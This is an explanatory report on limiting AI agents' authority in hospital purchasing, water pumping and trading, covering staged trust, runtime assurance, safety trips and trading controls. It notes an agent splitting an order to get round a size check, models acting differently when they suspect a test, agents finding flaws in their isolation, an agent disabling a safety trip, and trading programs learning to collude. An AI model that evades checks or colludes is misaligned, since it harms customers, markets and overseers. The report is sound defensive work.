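After 3,000 shadow decisions without a serious error, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the error rate of about 0.1%. If the agent then places 100 orders a day, each capped at £1,000, and a bad order wastes its full value, the expected loss is at most about:

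100 orders × 0.1% × £1,000 = £100 a day

A hospital might well accept that in return for the staff time it saves. But £100 a day can describe two very different situations:

| Pattern of errors | Average loss | Loss on a bad day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One wrong order every ten days | £100 a day | £1,000 |
| All 100 orders wrong on one day in 1,000 | £100 a day | £100,000 |

The second pattern could arise if a supplier changed its price list from single items to boxes and the agent misread every line. The month in shadow mode would probably not reveal such a fault, since a problem that occurs on one day in 1,000 has about a 3% chance of occurring within 30 days.

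The figure of £100 a day holds only if errors are independent. If the system instead gets every decision wrong on a bad day, the hospital has 30 independent observations instead of 3,000. The upper bound on the frequency of bad days is then about one in ten, and the expected loss could be as high as £10,000 a day.

The hospital therefore also needs a cap on total daily spending. If its routine orders normally come to £20,000 a day, a cap of £25,000 would rarely block them, and would cut the most it could lose in a day from £100,000 to £25,000. The payment system should enforce the cap and count orders from every copy of the agent. Ten hospitals using the same agent with separate caps could lose £250,000 between them in a day to one shared fault.

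A total cap limits the loss per day, but the final loss also depends on how quickly somebody notices the fault. With a cap of £25,000 a day, three days of faulty orders would cost up to £75,000. Halving the time to detection reduces the maximum loss as much as halving the cap, without restricting legitimate orders.

The cap only limits how much money the agent can waste. If the agent orders the wrong syringes and a ward runs out, the harm may be much greater than the price of the order, so the hospital also needs a low-stock alarm that works independently of the agent. In an epidemic, the hospital may suddenly need to order three times as much as usual, so a manager, but not the agent, should be able to raise the cap for a few days.

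### Driverless cars in California

For years, California has granted permission in stages for self-driving cars, which can kill people. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing them with a safety driver, testing them without one, and offering them to the public. The Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may charge passengers.

On 10 August 2023, the commission allowed Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to run a paid service throughout San Francisco at all hours. Eight days later, after several incidents, including a collision with a fire engine, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet. The company agreed to run a total of no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night.

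On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. On 24 October, the DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits but let the company keep its permit to test with a safety driver, in effect sending it back to an earlier stage.

Three weeks passed between the accident and the suspension, partly because the DMV did not at first know about the dragging. It accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information, and Cruise later admitted giving federal regulators a false report of the crash. A demotion rule depends on accurate information about what went wrong, so an AI agent's owner should not control the only record of it.

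The accident also shows why even a few incidents can matter. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how their software responded after a collision, because any of them might have done the same thing. One human driver's bad decision would not have justified taking hundreds of other drivers off the road.

### Planned changes to medical devices

California's stages mainly determine where and how a car may drive. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has dealt more directly with changes to the software itself. A manufacturer that significantly modifies a medical device normally needs another FDA review, so regularly retraining an AI model could require a long series of reviews.

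Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with a medical device. The plan describes the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will make and test each one, and their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without another review, as long as it follows the plan.

For instance, the maker of software that looks for fractures in X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from new types of scanner. The plan could require the new version to find at least as many fractures as the old one on a fixed set of test images, with no more false alarms. If the new version fails, the maker cannot release it. Making the software look for tumours too would require a new review, because that changes the device's purpose.

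An organisation that runs an AI agent could use both approaches, with stages to set what the agent may do and a change plan to determine which updates let it keep its stage. The plan would suit small updates, such as a new supplier list or revised instructions. It would be much less useful when the developer replaces the whole model, because nobody can describe in advance how a general-purpose model will differ from its predecessor.

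### Does a good record at low stakes predict anything?

The main objection to staged trust is that an agent may do well with small orders and badly with large ones. Large orders involve different products and contracts, so the agent's past decisions may not prepare it well for them. Fraudsters will try harder to deceive an agent that can spend £1 million than one that can spend £1,000. And a model that behaves differently when it suspects a test might also behave differently once it has more power.

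Organisations promote people on similar evidence, and those people sometimes disappoint too. But promoting an agent may give all its copies more autonomy at once, whereas people are promoted one at a time.

One response is to treat every higher limit as a new permission that needs its own evidence. The agent could place orders of up to £1,000 while handling orders of up to £10,000 in shadow mode. Higher stakes should also require more evidence. If the hospital raises the cap tenfold and still wants an expected loss of at most £100 a day, the agent's error rate must be below 0.01%. Showing this would take 30,000 decisions without a serious error, or 300 days in shadow mode instead of 30.

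This works for decisions that come up often, but important decisions tend to be rare. If the hospital signs two large equipment contracts a week, collecting 3,000 would take about 29 years. Simulated contracts could add to the record, but they are weaker evidence because the agent may recognise that they are simulated, and the people who write them may leave out unusual cases. The objection therefore holds for rare and costly decisions. A record of small orders can't justify letting the agent sign large contracts, so a person who has time to read them should keep signing them.

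The other part of the objection is that an update may void the record, since the new model did not make the old decisions. If the developer released a new version every two months and each needed a month in shadow mode, the agent could place orders only half the time. The hospital can avoid this by letting the old version keep placing orders while the new one runs in shadow mode.

It can also give the new version the 3,000 recorded cases. Where both versions make the same decision, the specialist's earlier judgement still holds. If they differ in 40 cases, the specialist has to examine only those 40, which might take a day. This is a good way to discover quickly that a new version is worse, but it is less convincing as proof that the version is safe, because the two may agree on every recorded case and still react differently to a shortage that isn't in the records.

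Both methods work only if the old version remains available. If the developer withdraws it before the new one has proved reliable enough to replace it, the agent has to return to shadow mode and the buyers have to place all 100 orders a day themselves.

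## How can an AI system's control of critical equipment be limited?

Industrial equipment runs on control loops. In a water main, for example, a sensor measures the pressure, a controller compares it with a target, and an actuator changes the speed of a pump or the position of a valve. The controller is usually a small, rugged computer that repeats this cycle many times a second. A supervisory system lets operators watch the whole station and change the targets. Engineers call all of this equipment operational technology.

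An AI agent would normally work at the supervisory level, sending the controller new targets. A language model that takes several seconds to answer is too slow to replace the controller.

Many errors in controlling critical equipment have physical effects that can't be reversed. A wrong command can burst a water main, and closing a circuit breaker at the wrong moment can kill someone repairing the line. Problems can also escalate before operators notice them, according to CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US agency published in December with partners from six other countries.

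### One command, four layers

Suppose a frozen sensor at the pumping station shows the reservoir as nearly empty. Pump 3 has been running at 60% for hours, and the agent orders an increase to 95%. A repair crew has closed a valve downstream, so faster pumping will raise the pressure in the main. Four layers of protection can keep this command from bursting a pipe.

| Layer | What it does | Effect on this command | What it can miss |
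| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credential | Allows speed commands to pumps 1 to 3 only, and expires after 15 minutes | The command passes | Harmful commands that the agent has permission to send |
| Filter | Caps speed at 80%, and increases at 10 points an hour | The pump goes to 70% | Speeds that are usually safe but not with the valve closed |
| Backup controller | Takes over at a pressure of 9 bar | It slows the pumps | A faulty sensor, or pressure that rises faster than engineers assumed |
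| Safety trip | Cuts power to the pumps at 10 bar, using its own sensor | It stops the pumps if the backup has failed | A hidden fault in the trip |

The credential does not block this command, but it prevents the agent from accessing the relief valve or other stations. It also expires quickly, so the utility can stop the agent without having to reach it. Software can renew the credential every 15 minutes throughout the agent's 30-day mandate, but if the duty engineer blocks the renewal, the agent soon loses access.

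The filter calculates:

new speed = the smallest of: requested speed, 80%, lowest speed in the past hour + 10 points

Here the three values are 95%, 80% and 70%, so the pump goes to 70%. Using the past hour's lowest speed prevents the agent from getting around the limit with many small increases. The filter could also reject the command. Lowering the requested speed instead keeps the water flowing, but then the filter has to report the actual speed to the agent, which would otherwise plan for a pump running at 95%.

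### A simpler controller that takes over

The third layer is an example of the Simplex architecture. An advanced controller that nobody can fully verify runs the equipment, and a monitor hands control to a simple, well-tested controller when the equipment gets too close to a limit. Simplex belongs to a wider field called runtime assurance.

The monitor has to act well before the limit. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain this with a car heading for a wall. If the car is at distance d and its brakes slow it at rate a, it can stop only if its speed v satisfies:

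v² ≤ 2 × a × d

A car 50 metres from an obstacle, with brakes that slow it by 8 metres per second every second, can stop in time only if it is going no faster than about 28 metres per second. At 30 metres per second, it is already too late for any controller to prevent a collision.

At the pumping station, stopping the pumps abruptly would send a pressure surge through the pipes, so the backup controller takes 20 seconds to slow them. If the pressure can rise by at most 0.05 bar per second, it could rise by up to 1 bar in that time. The backup must therefore take over at 9 bar to keep the pressure below 10 bar.

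The US Air Force uses the same principle to protect human pilots. In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 passed out in a turn, and the plane fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected that the plane was about to crash, levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

A big advantage of this design is that the backup's guarantee doesn't depend on how the advanced controller works. When the utility installs a new version of the AI model, the agent's past record may become worthless, but engineers don't have to verify the backup again. However, Hobbs and colleagues do not regard runtime assurance as a substitute for some confidence in the main controller.

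The guarantee depends on the engineers' description of the equipment. If trapped air makes the pressure rise by 0.1 bar per second, taking over at 9 bar is too late. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), which applies Simplex to systems built on large AI models, adds that a takeover threshold estimated from tests is useful evidence but not a formal guarantee.

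The utility also has to decide when the agent gets control back. If this happens as soon as the pressure drops below 9 bar, the agent may push it straight up again. It would be safer to leave the backup in charge until an engineer has found the cause.

Simplex works less well when the agent's actions can't be expressed as simple quantities such as speed or pressure. If an agent rewrites a controller's program, no equation gives the change's distance from the safety limit. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes a way to check such changes in cloud computing systems, but describes its assurance as probabilistic. A utility would do better to deny the agent permission to reprogram controllers.

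### How much protection does a safety trip give?

Engineers call each occasion on which the trip has to act a demand. As Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* explains, the basic calculation is:

hazardous events per year = demands per year × chance that the trip fails on demand

If the station has one demand a year and the trip fails once in 1,000 demands, a hazardous event happens once in 1,000 years on average. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one is about 3%. A company with 50 such stations would average one every 20 years.

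The figure of 1 in 1,000 depends on how often engineers test the trip. Suppose the trip develops a hidden fault once in 500 years on average, and engineers test it every year. A fault will last six months on average before a test reveals it, so the trip is out of order for a thousandth of the time.

IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, allows this calculation only if demands come no more than once a year. An AI agent could easily cause more demands than that. If the utility tells the agent to save energy, and pumping uses the least energy just below the pressure limit, the agent will tend to operate there.

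Suppose the AI system causes 100 demands a year. If the trip fails at random, like a breaker that sticks once in 1,000 operations, the station will have a hazardous event about every ten years. If the trip fails because of hidden faults, the formula exaggerates the danger. Each fault leads to a hazardous event at the next demand, about four days later, so these events are about as common as the faults, at one in 500 years. The yearly test prevents almost none of them, because a demand nearly always comes first. For this reason, the standard uses dangerous failures per hour instead when demands exceed one a year, as Analog Devices notes.

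Counting demands on the trip gives the utility an early warning. Measuring the rate of hazardous events would take centuries, but the utility can notice within months that the agent keeps setting off the trip, and reduce the agent's permissions.

A good test record for the AI agent does not justify a much weaker trip, the safety system that automatically shuts the equipment down. Under IEC 61508, designers can't assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once every 100,000 hours (about 11 years). To claim a lower rate, they have to build the control system to the standard's requirements for safety systems, which would be extremely hard for a large AI model.

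The calculation is also invalid if the agent can alter the trip, because the demand and the failure are then no longer independent. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that the agent, or an attacker using its credential, disables the trip and then raises the pressure. This would cause one hazardous event a century on average, ten times as many as before, and making the trip more reliable would not help. Attackers have compromised a safety system before, installing malware in one at a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017.

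The trip should therefore have its own sensor and wiring and no network connection to the agent, and changing its settings should require a person with a key at the station. Physical separation is preferable to software isolation because OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws in the software meant to isolate them. The backup controller and the trip also need separate pressure sensors, or one broken sensor could disable both.

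### Google's data centre cooling

In one of the best-documented cases of AI controlling industrial equipment, Google and DeepMind built a system in 2016 that recommended how to cool Google's data centres with less energy. Operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, so the companies let the system control the cooling directly.

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an AI system that controlled cooling in data centres. Every five minutes, the system sent readings from thousands of sensors to neural networks in the cloud, which predicted how different actions would affect energy use and temperature. It discarded any action for which confidence was low, then chose the one predicted to use the least energy within limits set by the operators. The data centre's own control system checked that action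 against a separate set of limits before carrying it out.

If the AI violated a limit, control passed automatically to a neutral state, gradually enough to avoid sudden changes. Operators could also switch back to conventional rules at any time. These safeguards correspond roughly to the filter and the backup controller at the pumping station. None of the eight safeguards that Gamble and Gao list is an independent safety trip.

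Cooling was 12% more efficient than before when the system launched, and around 30% more efficient after nine months. The companies attribute the gain to more training data. The figures are the companies' own, and compare the system with past performance rather than with similar data centres that did not use it.

Gamble and Gao write that they deliberately kept the system within narrower limits than it could have used, giving up some energy savings. The earlier version, which only made recommendations, saved around 40% of cooling energy, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). The later system's figure is about ten percentage points lower, but the two figures may use different baselines, so the difference doesn't show how much the limits reduced savings.

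Cooling is a relatively easy case because temperatures usually change slowly enough for a five-minute cycle, and conventional controls can take over at any time. The system also used neural networks built for one purpose rather than a general-purpose language model, so its success is weak evidence of how an agent built on such a model would behave at a pumping station.

### How much authority does AI have now?

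Most of the industrial uses that CISA lists involve no direct control. Predictive models look for early signs of equipment faults, estimate when a machine will need maintenance, and make recommendations to operators. Language models typically run in the business network, where they may analyse data exported from the plant. However, some modern controllers run small, pre-trained models for tasks such as balancing loads.

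In power grids, AI-equipped drones and robots inspect transmission towers, and equipment suppliers offer models that predict changes in grid frequency. These models can't open a breaker, though a wrong prediction may mislead an operator.

In 2022, the Japanese company Yokogawa announced that its AI had controlled a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days, adjusting valves that operators had previously managed by hand. The plant later adopted the AI permanently. Like Google's system, it performed one narrow task.

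*Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) argues that AI systems managing communication networks still lack a runtime assurance layer. It proposes adding one that continuously checks the AI's actions against operating limits.

### What the guidance recommends

In voluntary guidance, CISA and its partners advise operators to limit how much AI actively controls equipment without a human in the loop. They are firmer about language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They also want operators to set thresholds at which equipment returns to conventional automation or manual control, and to make sure staff keep the skills to run it.

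The agencies' advice on networks is difficult to combine with AI control. They prefer plants to send data out to an AI system without giving that system lasting access. This works well for predicting maintenance, but an agent that controls pumps must send commands into the plant. Google's cloud-based system would fit this advice poorly. A utility could run the model on a computer inside the station, or accept commands only through a narrow gateway that contains the filter.

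In its AI plan for 2023 to 2027, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ranks uses of AI by autonomy, from offering insight to operating without people, and suggests that higher levels may need more scrutiny. In 2024 it joined the British and Canadian nuclear regulators in advising developers to consider both how autonomous an AI system is and what would happen if it failed.

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, propose matching the human role to the task:

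| Human role | Suitable tasks |
| --- | --- |
| None in routine operation | Balancing a power grid within milliseconds |
| Supervises and can take over | Predictive maintenance, steady operation |
| Approves each important action | Restoring or reconfiguring a service |
| Sets goals and limits | Large failures, cyberattacks and other crises |

One conceptual paper, which includes no experiments, mainly argues that AI systems handle ordinary variation well because they learn from past data, but become unpredictable in a crisis unlike anything in that data. Infrastructure is also tightly connected, so a small failure in the electricity supply can spread to water and communications.

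The first row is a weaker argument for AI than it seems, because language models, like people, are too slow to act within milliseconds, and grids already use automatic relays with fixed rules for much of this work. A utility that wanted to replace a relay with an AI model would need to show that the model performs better than the relay, not just that it is faster than a person.

The last two rows have a different problem. They give people the most responsibility in an emergency, when they have had little recent practice and may be under great stress. Sharma and Pursiainen recognise that stress worsens human judgement, and recommend training with simulations. A person or another system also has to notice that the crisis has started. The pumping station's operating envelope deals with part of this by requiring the agent to hand over to a person whenever two sensors disagree.

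### When stopping is dangerous

Many safety systems stop the equipment, but some equipment, such as an aircraft in flight, is dangerous when it stops. Hobbs and colleagues suggest that a backup controller could instead fly an aircraft in circles at a safe height, or move a spacecraft to a safe orbit.

An off-switch for an AI system that controls reactor cooling would have to stop the AI and start another cooling controller, because nuclear fuel still needs cooling after the reactor shuts down. A reactor shuts down within seconds, but immediately afterwards its fuel still produces heat equal to about 6% of full power. In 2011, the operating reactors at Fukushima shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but the tsunami then disabled the cooling and the fuel in three of them melted.

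The pumping station is in between. If the reservoir is 70% full and the town uses five percentage points an hour, it will be empty 14 hours after the pumps stop. If the fire service needs the last 20%, the utility has ten hours to restart them. Stopping the pumps is therefore safe at first but becomes dangerous later. If the pipes lose pressure, dirty water can also leak into them.

The utility should write down how long each safe state lasts and who must act before it ends. Here the trip could stop the pumps and immediately call the duty engineer. If nobody has responded after six hours and the pressure is normal, a simple float switch could restart one pump at low speed. This restart would need its own safety analysis, because the trip may have stopped the pumps for a good reason.

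Stopping many systems at once is harder. If a developer finds a fault and the utility withdraws the agent from all 50 stations in the same minute, its engineers may have to handle 50 changes of control at once. In a power grid, suddenly disconnecting many generators could cause a blackout. Unless the fault is immediately dangerous, it is better to withdraw the agent from a few sites at a time.

### Do tight limits remove the benefit?

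A capable controller is valuable partly because it finds ways of operating that people have not tried, and tight limits may rule these out. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) point out that a Simplex system can let its advanced controller operate only in states from which engineers have proved the backup can recover. If the proof is cautious, the backup will take over when there is no danger.

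At the pumping station, the backup takes over at 9 bar, a threshold based on the assumption that pressure could rise by 0.05 bar per second. If better measurements show that it never rises faster than 0.02 bar per second, the threshold can be raised to 9.6 bar. An agent that pumps most efficiently at 9.3 bar could then operate at that pressure, with no increase in risk if the measurements are right.

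Researchers are working on less restrictive backups. Jäger and colleagues let a mobile robot choose among several backup controllers and recalculate the safe region as conditions change. In their tests, the system stayed safe even when they introduced faults. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes a system whose safe and advanced parts exchange information, which can reduce unnecessary takeovers. This exchange also creates more ways for a fault in the advanced part to affect the safe one, so engineers would need to restrict what passes between them.

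Whether wider limits are worthwhile depends on their benefits and risks. Suppose the station spends $1 million a year on electricity, and the agent saves 12% with wide limits but only 8% with narrow ones. Wide limits then save an extra $40,000 a year. If they also raise the yearly chance of a $2 million burst from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, they add $18,000 a year in expected damage, so they still appear worthwhile.

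The utility can see the saving on its electricity bill, but it may not be able to check the 1 in 100 estimate for decades. If the real chance is 3 in 100, the utility loses money with the wide limits. The calculation also leaves out injuries that a burst main might cause.

The utility can keep the trip strict with little loss of benefit, because a well-run station almost never reaches it. Most of the lost benefit comes from the filter and the takeover pressure, which the utility can relax in stages as it collects measurements.

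This approach works for routine pumping, where engineers can measure the limits in advance. It works much less well for tasks such as restoring power after a blackout, where the best plan may involve a switching sequence that nobody has analysed. For those tasks, the agent can still propose a plan, which engineers can test in a simulator before an operator approves it. This takes more time and effort than letting the agent act alone, but blackouts are rare.

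## How can an AI system's trading be limited?

A fund that lets an AI agent trade can put checks between the agent and the exchange, much as a water utility can put a filter between its agent and the pumps. Unlike the utility's agent, the fund's agent shares a market with other firms' agents, so an order that is harmless by itself can do damage when many firms send it at once.

Firms have traded with automatic programs for decades, and regulators wrote detailed rules for these programs long before anyone used a language model to trade. The rules also cover AI agents because they apply to any software that decides when, at what price or in what quantity to trade.

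### How much authority do firms delegate now?

The fullest UK figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), its fourth survey on AI, run with the FCA. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded but only 105 completed the full survey, on which most of the detailed findings are based. The results therefore describe those firms rather than the whole sector.

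Of the 105 firms, 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. Business Quarter reports that 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. These groups overlap because one firm can run several kinds of agent.

Trading and payments are among the tasks that firms are least willing to hand over to AI agents. Fewer than 10% used or planned to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

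In another survey, cited by CIO Dive, the nonprofit Cloud Security Alliance found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy. The gap between this and the UK result may be smaller than it seems, because "autonomy" could include acting within set restrictions, which 46% of the UK firms already allow.

The UK figures also count firms rather than money. The ten respondents with the most AI had 62% of the systems that firms rated highly material, so a policy change at one large bank could matter more than one at dozens of small firms.

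### One order and its controls

Suppose a fund's agent reads a false report about a company whose shares trade at £5 and decides to sell 500,000 shares at any price down to £4.

| Control | Limit | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permitted instruments | An approved list of shares | The company is on the list, so the order passes |
| Price check | At most 5% from the last price | The check rejects the order, and the agent tries again with a minimum price of £4.90 |
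| Size check | At most £250,000 per order | The check rejects an order worth £2.45 million, and the agent splits it into ten |
| Position limit | At most £2 million of sales a day | Eight orders pass, worth £1.96 million, and the last two fail |
| Loss limit | No new trades once the day's losses reach £50,000 | Nothing yet, because losses appear only after a trade |
| Cancellation | Unfilled orders expire after ten minutes | Five orders find buyers, and three expire |
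| Kill switch | Staff can cancel all waiting orders and block new ones | Staff use it when they learn that the report was false |
| Circuit breaker | The exchange halts trading after a sharp fall | Nothing, because the price never falls that far |

If the price returns to £5, the fund loses at most 10p on each of 250,000 shares, or £25,000. Without the checks, it could have lost up to £500,000.

The agent got around the size check by splitting its order, which human traders also do for good reasons. Stopping this requires a cap on the total, as with the hospital's supplies. The fund should run these checks outside the agent's control and give the agent no other route to the exchange.

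A kill switch stops orders but does not reverse trades already made. Suppose the agent buys £10 million of shares and plans to sell futures, which would gain money for the fund if the market fell. If staff press the switch between the two steps, the fund is left with £10 million of unprotected shares, and a 3% fall would cost it £300,000. A trader therefore has to be ready to take over the position, just as the water utility needs another controller when it stops its agent.

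Exchanges run circuit breakers, which apply to everyone who trades there. In the United States, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The 15-minute halts don't apply in the last 35 minutes of trading.

### What the rules require

The main US rule is the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, adopted in 2010. The European Union's equivalent is RTS 6, a set of technical standards that has applied since 2018. The UK kept RTS 6 when it left the EU.

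| | US Market Access Rule | EU RTS 6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who must comply | Brokers with direct access to a market, including for customers' orders | Investment firms that trade by algorithm |
| Checks before an order leaves | Credit and capital limits; rejection of orders with a wrong-looking price or size, and of duplicates | Price limits, maximum order value and volume, a cap on messages, risk limits |
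| Testing | A yearly review of the controls, but no set test for an algorithm | Tests away from live markets, a compatibility test with the exchange, and a yearly stress test at twice the busiest recent volume |
| Staged deployment | Not specified | Limits at launch on the number of instruments and exchanges, the orders and the positions |
| Stopping | Automatic blocking of orders that breach a limit, but no separate kill switch | A way to cancel any or all unfilled orders immediately |
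| Responsibility | The broker controls the checks, and its chief executive certifies them every year | A designated person authorises each launch, and staff monitor trading in real time |

RTS 6 already requires much of what the earlier sections recommend for other equipment, including a test environment, a limited initial rollout and an off-switch. After a set number of repeated trades, a throttle must also disable the strategy until a staff member turns it back on.

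RTS 6 fits AI agents less well in two places. Its stress test checks whether software can cope with heavy traffic, but an agent may pass it and still misread the news. RTS 6 also requires new testing before a substantial update, but a firm that rents its model may not know when the supplier has changed it. In the UK survey, 81% of firms relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts for their most important outside systems, and 凤凰网 reports that only 24% said they understood such systems in depth.

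At meetings in late 2025, several firms told the Bank of England that the usual way of validating a model, by tracing how its inputs lead to its outputs, would not be sustainable for AI agents. They wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes, according to the Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026). Firms have an interest in lighter validation, but they are probably right that nobody can trace a large language model's decisions in this way. Order limits then have to be stricter, because firms would be relying on them more.

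### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in the software that sent its orders to exchanges. The software did not use AI. The SEC's 2013 order against the firm describes what happened.

Knight's system had an old function that split a customer's order into small ones and kept sending them until a counter showed that the order was complete. Knight stopped using the function in 2003 and moved the counter elsewhere in the code in 2005, without retesting the function. In 2012 its engineers wrote a new feature that reused the signal that had once switched the old function on. They accidentally left the new code off one of the eight servers.

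When the market opened, the signal activated the old function on the eighth server. The function had no working counter, so it kept sending orders. While filling 212 small customer orders, Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in 45 minutes. It was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and it owed another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning.

| Control | What Knight had | Why it failed |
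| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing | Tests of new code | Nobody retested the old function after moving the counter |
| Staged deployment | Installation over several days | Nobody checked that all eight servers had the new code |
| Position limit | A $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares | The limit was not connected to anything that could block orders |
| Monitoring | 97 automatic emails before the market opened, and a screen showing positions | Staff did not treat the emails as alerts, and the screen relied on somebody noticing |
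| Stopping | Engineers trying to find the fault | The firm had no procedure for cutting off its orders |

The engineers tried to fix the problem by going back to an earlier version of the software, which is a common response to faulty code, but this made it worse. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, so the signal activated the old function there as well. The losses averaged about $10 million a minute. If they built up evenly, a switch that cut off all orders after five minutes would have saved roughly $400 million.

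The Market Access Rule was already in force when Knight had its accident. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule, but by then the firm had already lost its independence in a rescue by other investors. For the rule to prevent accidents, regulators have to test the limits themselves, for example by having a firm send an oversized order to a test exchange and checking whether its software blocks it.

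### Why limits on each firm are not enough

Suppose 30 funds each let an agent sell up to £2 million of the same bond in a day. Buyers will take £40 million at close to the current price. If bad news leads all 30 agents to sell as much as they can, they offer £60 million. The last £20 million can be sold only at much lower prices, even though every agent stayed within its firm's limit.

Lowering each limit to £1.33 million would bring the total down to £40 million. But buyers withdraw in a crisis. If they will take only £15 million, each limit has to fall to £500,000. On a day when just five funds need to sell, they could sell only £2.5 million in total, far less than the market can take. No fund can choose the right limit for itself, because it doesn't know what the others hold or plan to sell.

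Loss limits can add to the selling. If a fund's limit makes the agent sell its remaining bonds once losses reach a certain level, the first fall in price triggers more sales. Another £500,000 from each of the 30 funds would add £15 million of sales. A limit that only stops the agent from buying more avoids these extra sales, but leaves the fund holding bonds that may fall further.

In November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee made the same general point, that damage could arise even if every agent works as intended. Firms can also share faults. The three largest suppliers of AI models accounted for 54% of the supplier relationships in the UK survey, so one bad update could affect many firms on the same day. The fund experiments described earlier showed that copies of one model don't always act alike, but a firm can't count on them to act differently.

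### Can trading programs collude?

Agents may also cooperate when they should compete. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a market in which several trading programs had some information about an asset's true value. Other investors traded for reasons unrelated to that value, and a market maker, who stands ready to buy and sell, set the price. The programs used Q-learning, the trial-and-error method from the fund experiments. Although they could not communicate, they learned to trade cautiously and earned more than they would have by competing.

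A simplified example shows why caution is profitable. Two traders know that a share is worth £12 more than its current price. Every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by £1, and both pay the final price.

| Shares bought | Rise in price | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4,000 each (competition) | £8 | £16,000 each |
| 3,000 each (collusion) | £6 | £18,000 each |
| 4,500 by one, 3,000 by the other | £7.50 | £20,250 and £13,500 |

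A trader who stops colluding gains £2,250 once. If the other trader responds by competing, both earn £2,000 less in each following round than they would have by colluding, so stopping doesn't pay if the response lasts two rounds or more. Under collusion, the people who sell them the shares receive £2 a share less than they would under competition, and the price reflects less of what the traders know.

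Dou and colleagues found two ways programs arrive at this outcome. In one, there was little random trading, so the programs could detect from the price that somebody had traded aggressively. They responded by trading aggressively themselves for a while, then went back to trading cautiously. They learned this response, which is the threat in the example, without anybody programming it.

When random trading was heavy, the programs could not detect betrayal in this way, but they still learned to trade cautiously. Aggressive trades sometimes lost money through bad luck, and the programs then stopped trying them, as in the hot stove effect described earlier. If all the programs learn with the same bias, they all become too cautious and all profit from it.

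These results came from an artificial market and from learning programs much simpler than today's language models, so they do not show that AI agents collude on real exchanges. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), by Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer, provides related evidence about language models. When models set prices for competing products, they settled on prices above the competitive level without instructions to collude, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went.

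The usual trading controls would miss this behaviour. Colluding programs in the example buy 3,000 shares instead of 4,000, so they are less likely than honest competitors to reach a size or position limit. A better test would put several agents in a simulated market, make one trade aggressively for a few rounds, and see whether the others retaliate and then return to trading cautiously. That would catch the first kind of collusion. To catch the second, the evaluator would have to compare the agents' profits with what competing traders would earn.

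### Is an AI trader like a human one?

Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has warned about collusion for years. *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024) considers how trading firms' use of AI could threaten financial stability. According to a summary by Regulation Tomorrow (2024), he worried about unpredictable models, and about programs that collude or destabilise markets because nothing constrains their pursuit of profit. Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reports his warning that heads of trading would be held responsible if something went wrong. In October 2025, Hall told members of parliament that the Bank did not yet see a systemic risk from AI in markets, Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

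Hall returned to the subject in November 2026, when he was about to leave the committee. Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* that Hall thinks autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity, meaning the willingness of others to buy and sell.

Hall wants firms to make sure that AI agents comply with existing rules, and he did not ask for new regulations. He thinks AI agents may bring a "new age of delegation", but delegation is old, and so is the risk that an agent's aims differ from those of the person it acts for, which economists call a principal-agent problem. For example, a trader who receives a bonus for profits and bears none of the losses may take hidden risks. Banks respond with limits, supervision and accountability, and Hall wants firms to apply the same approach to AI agents.

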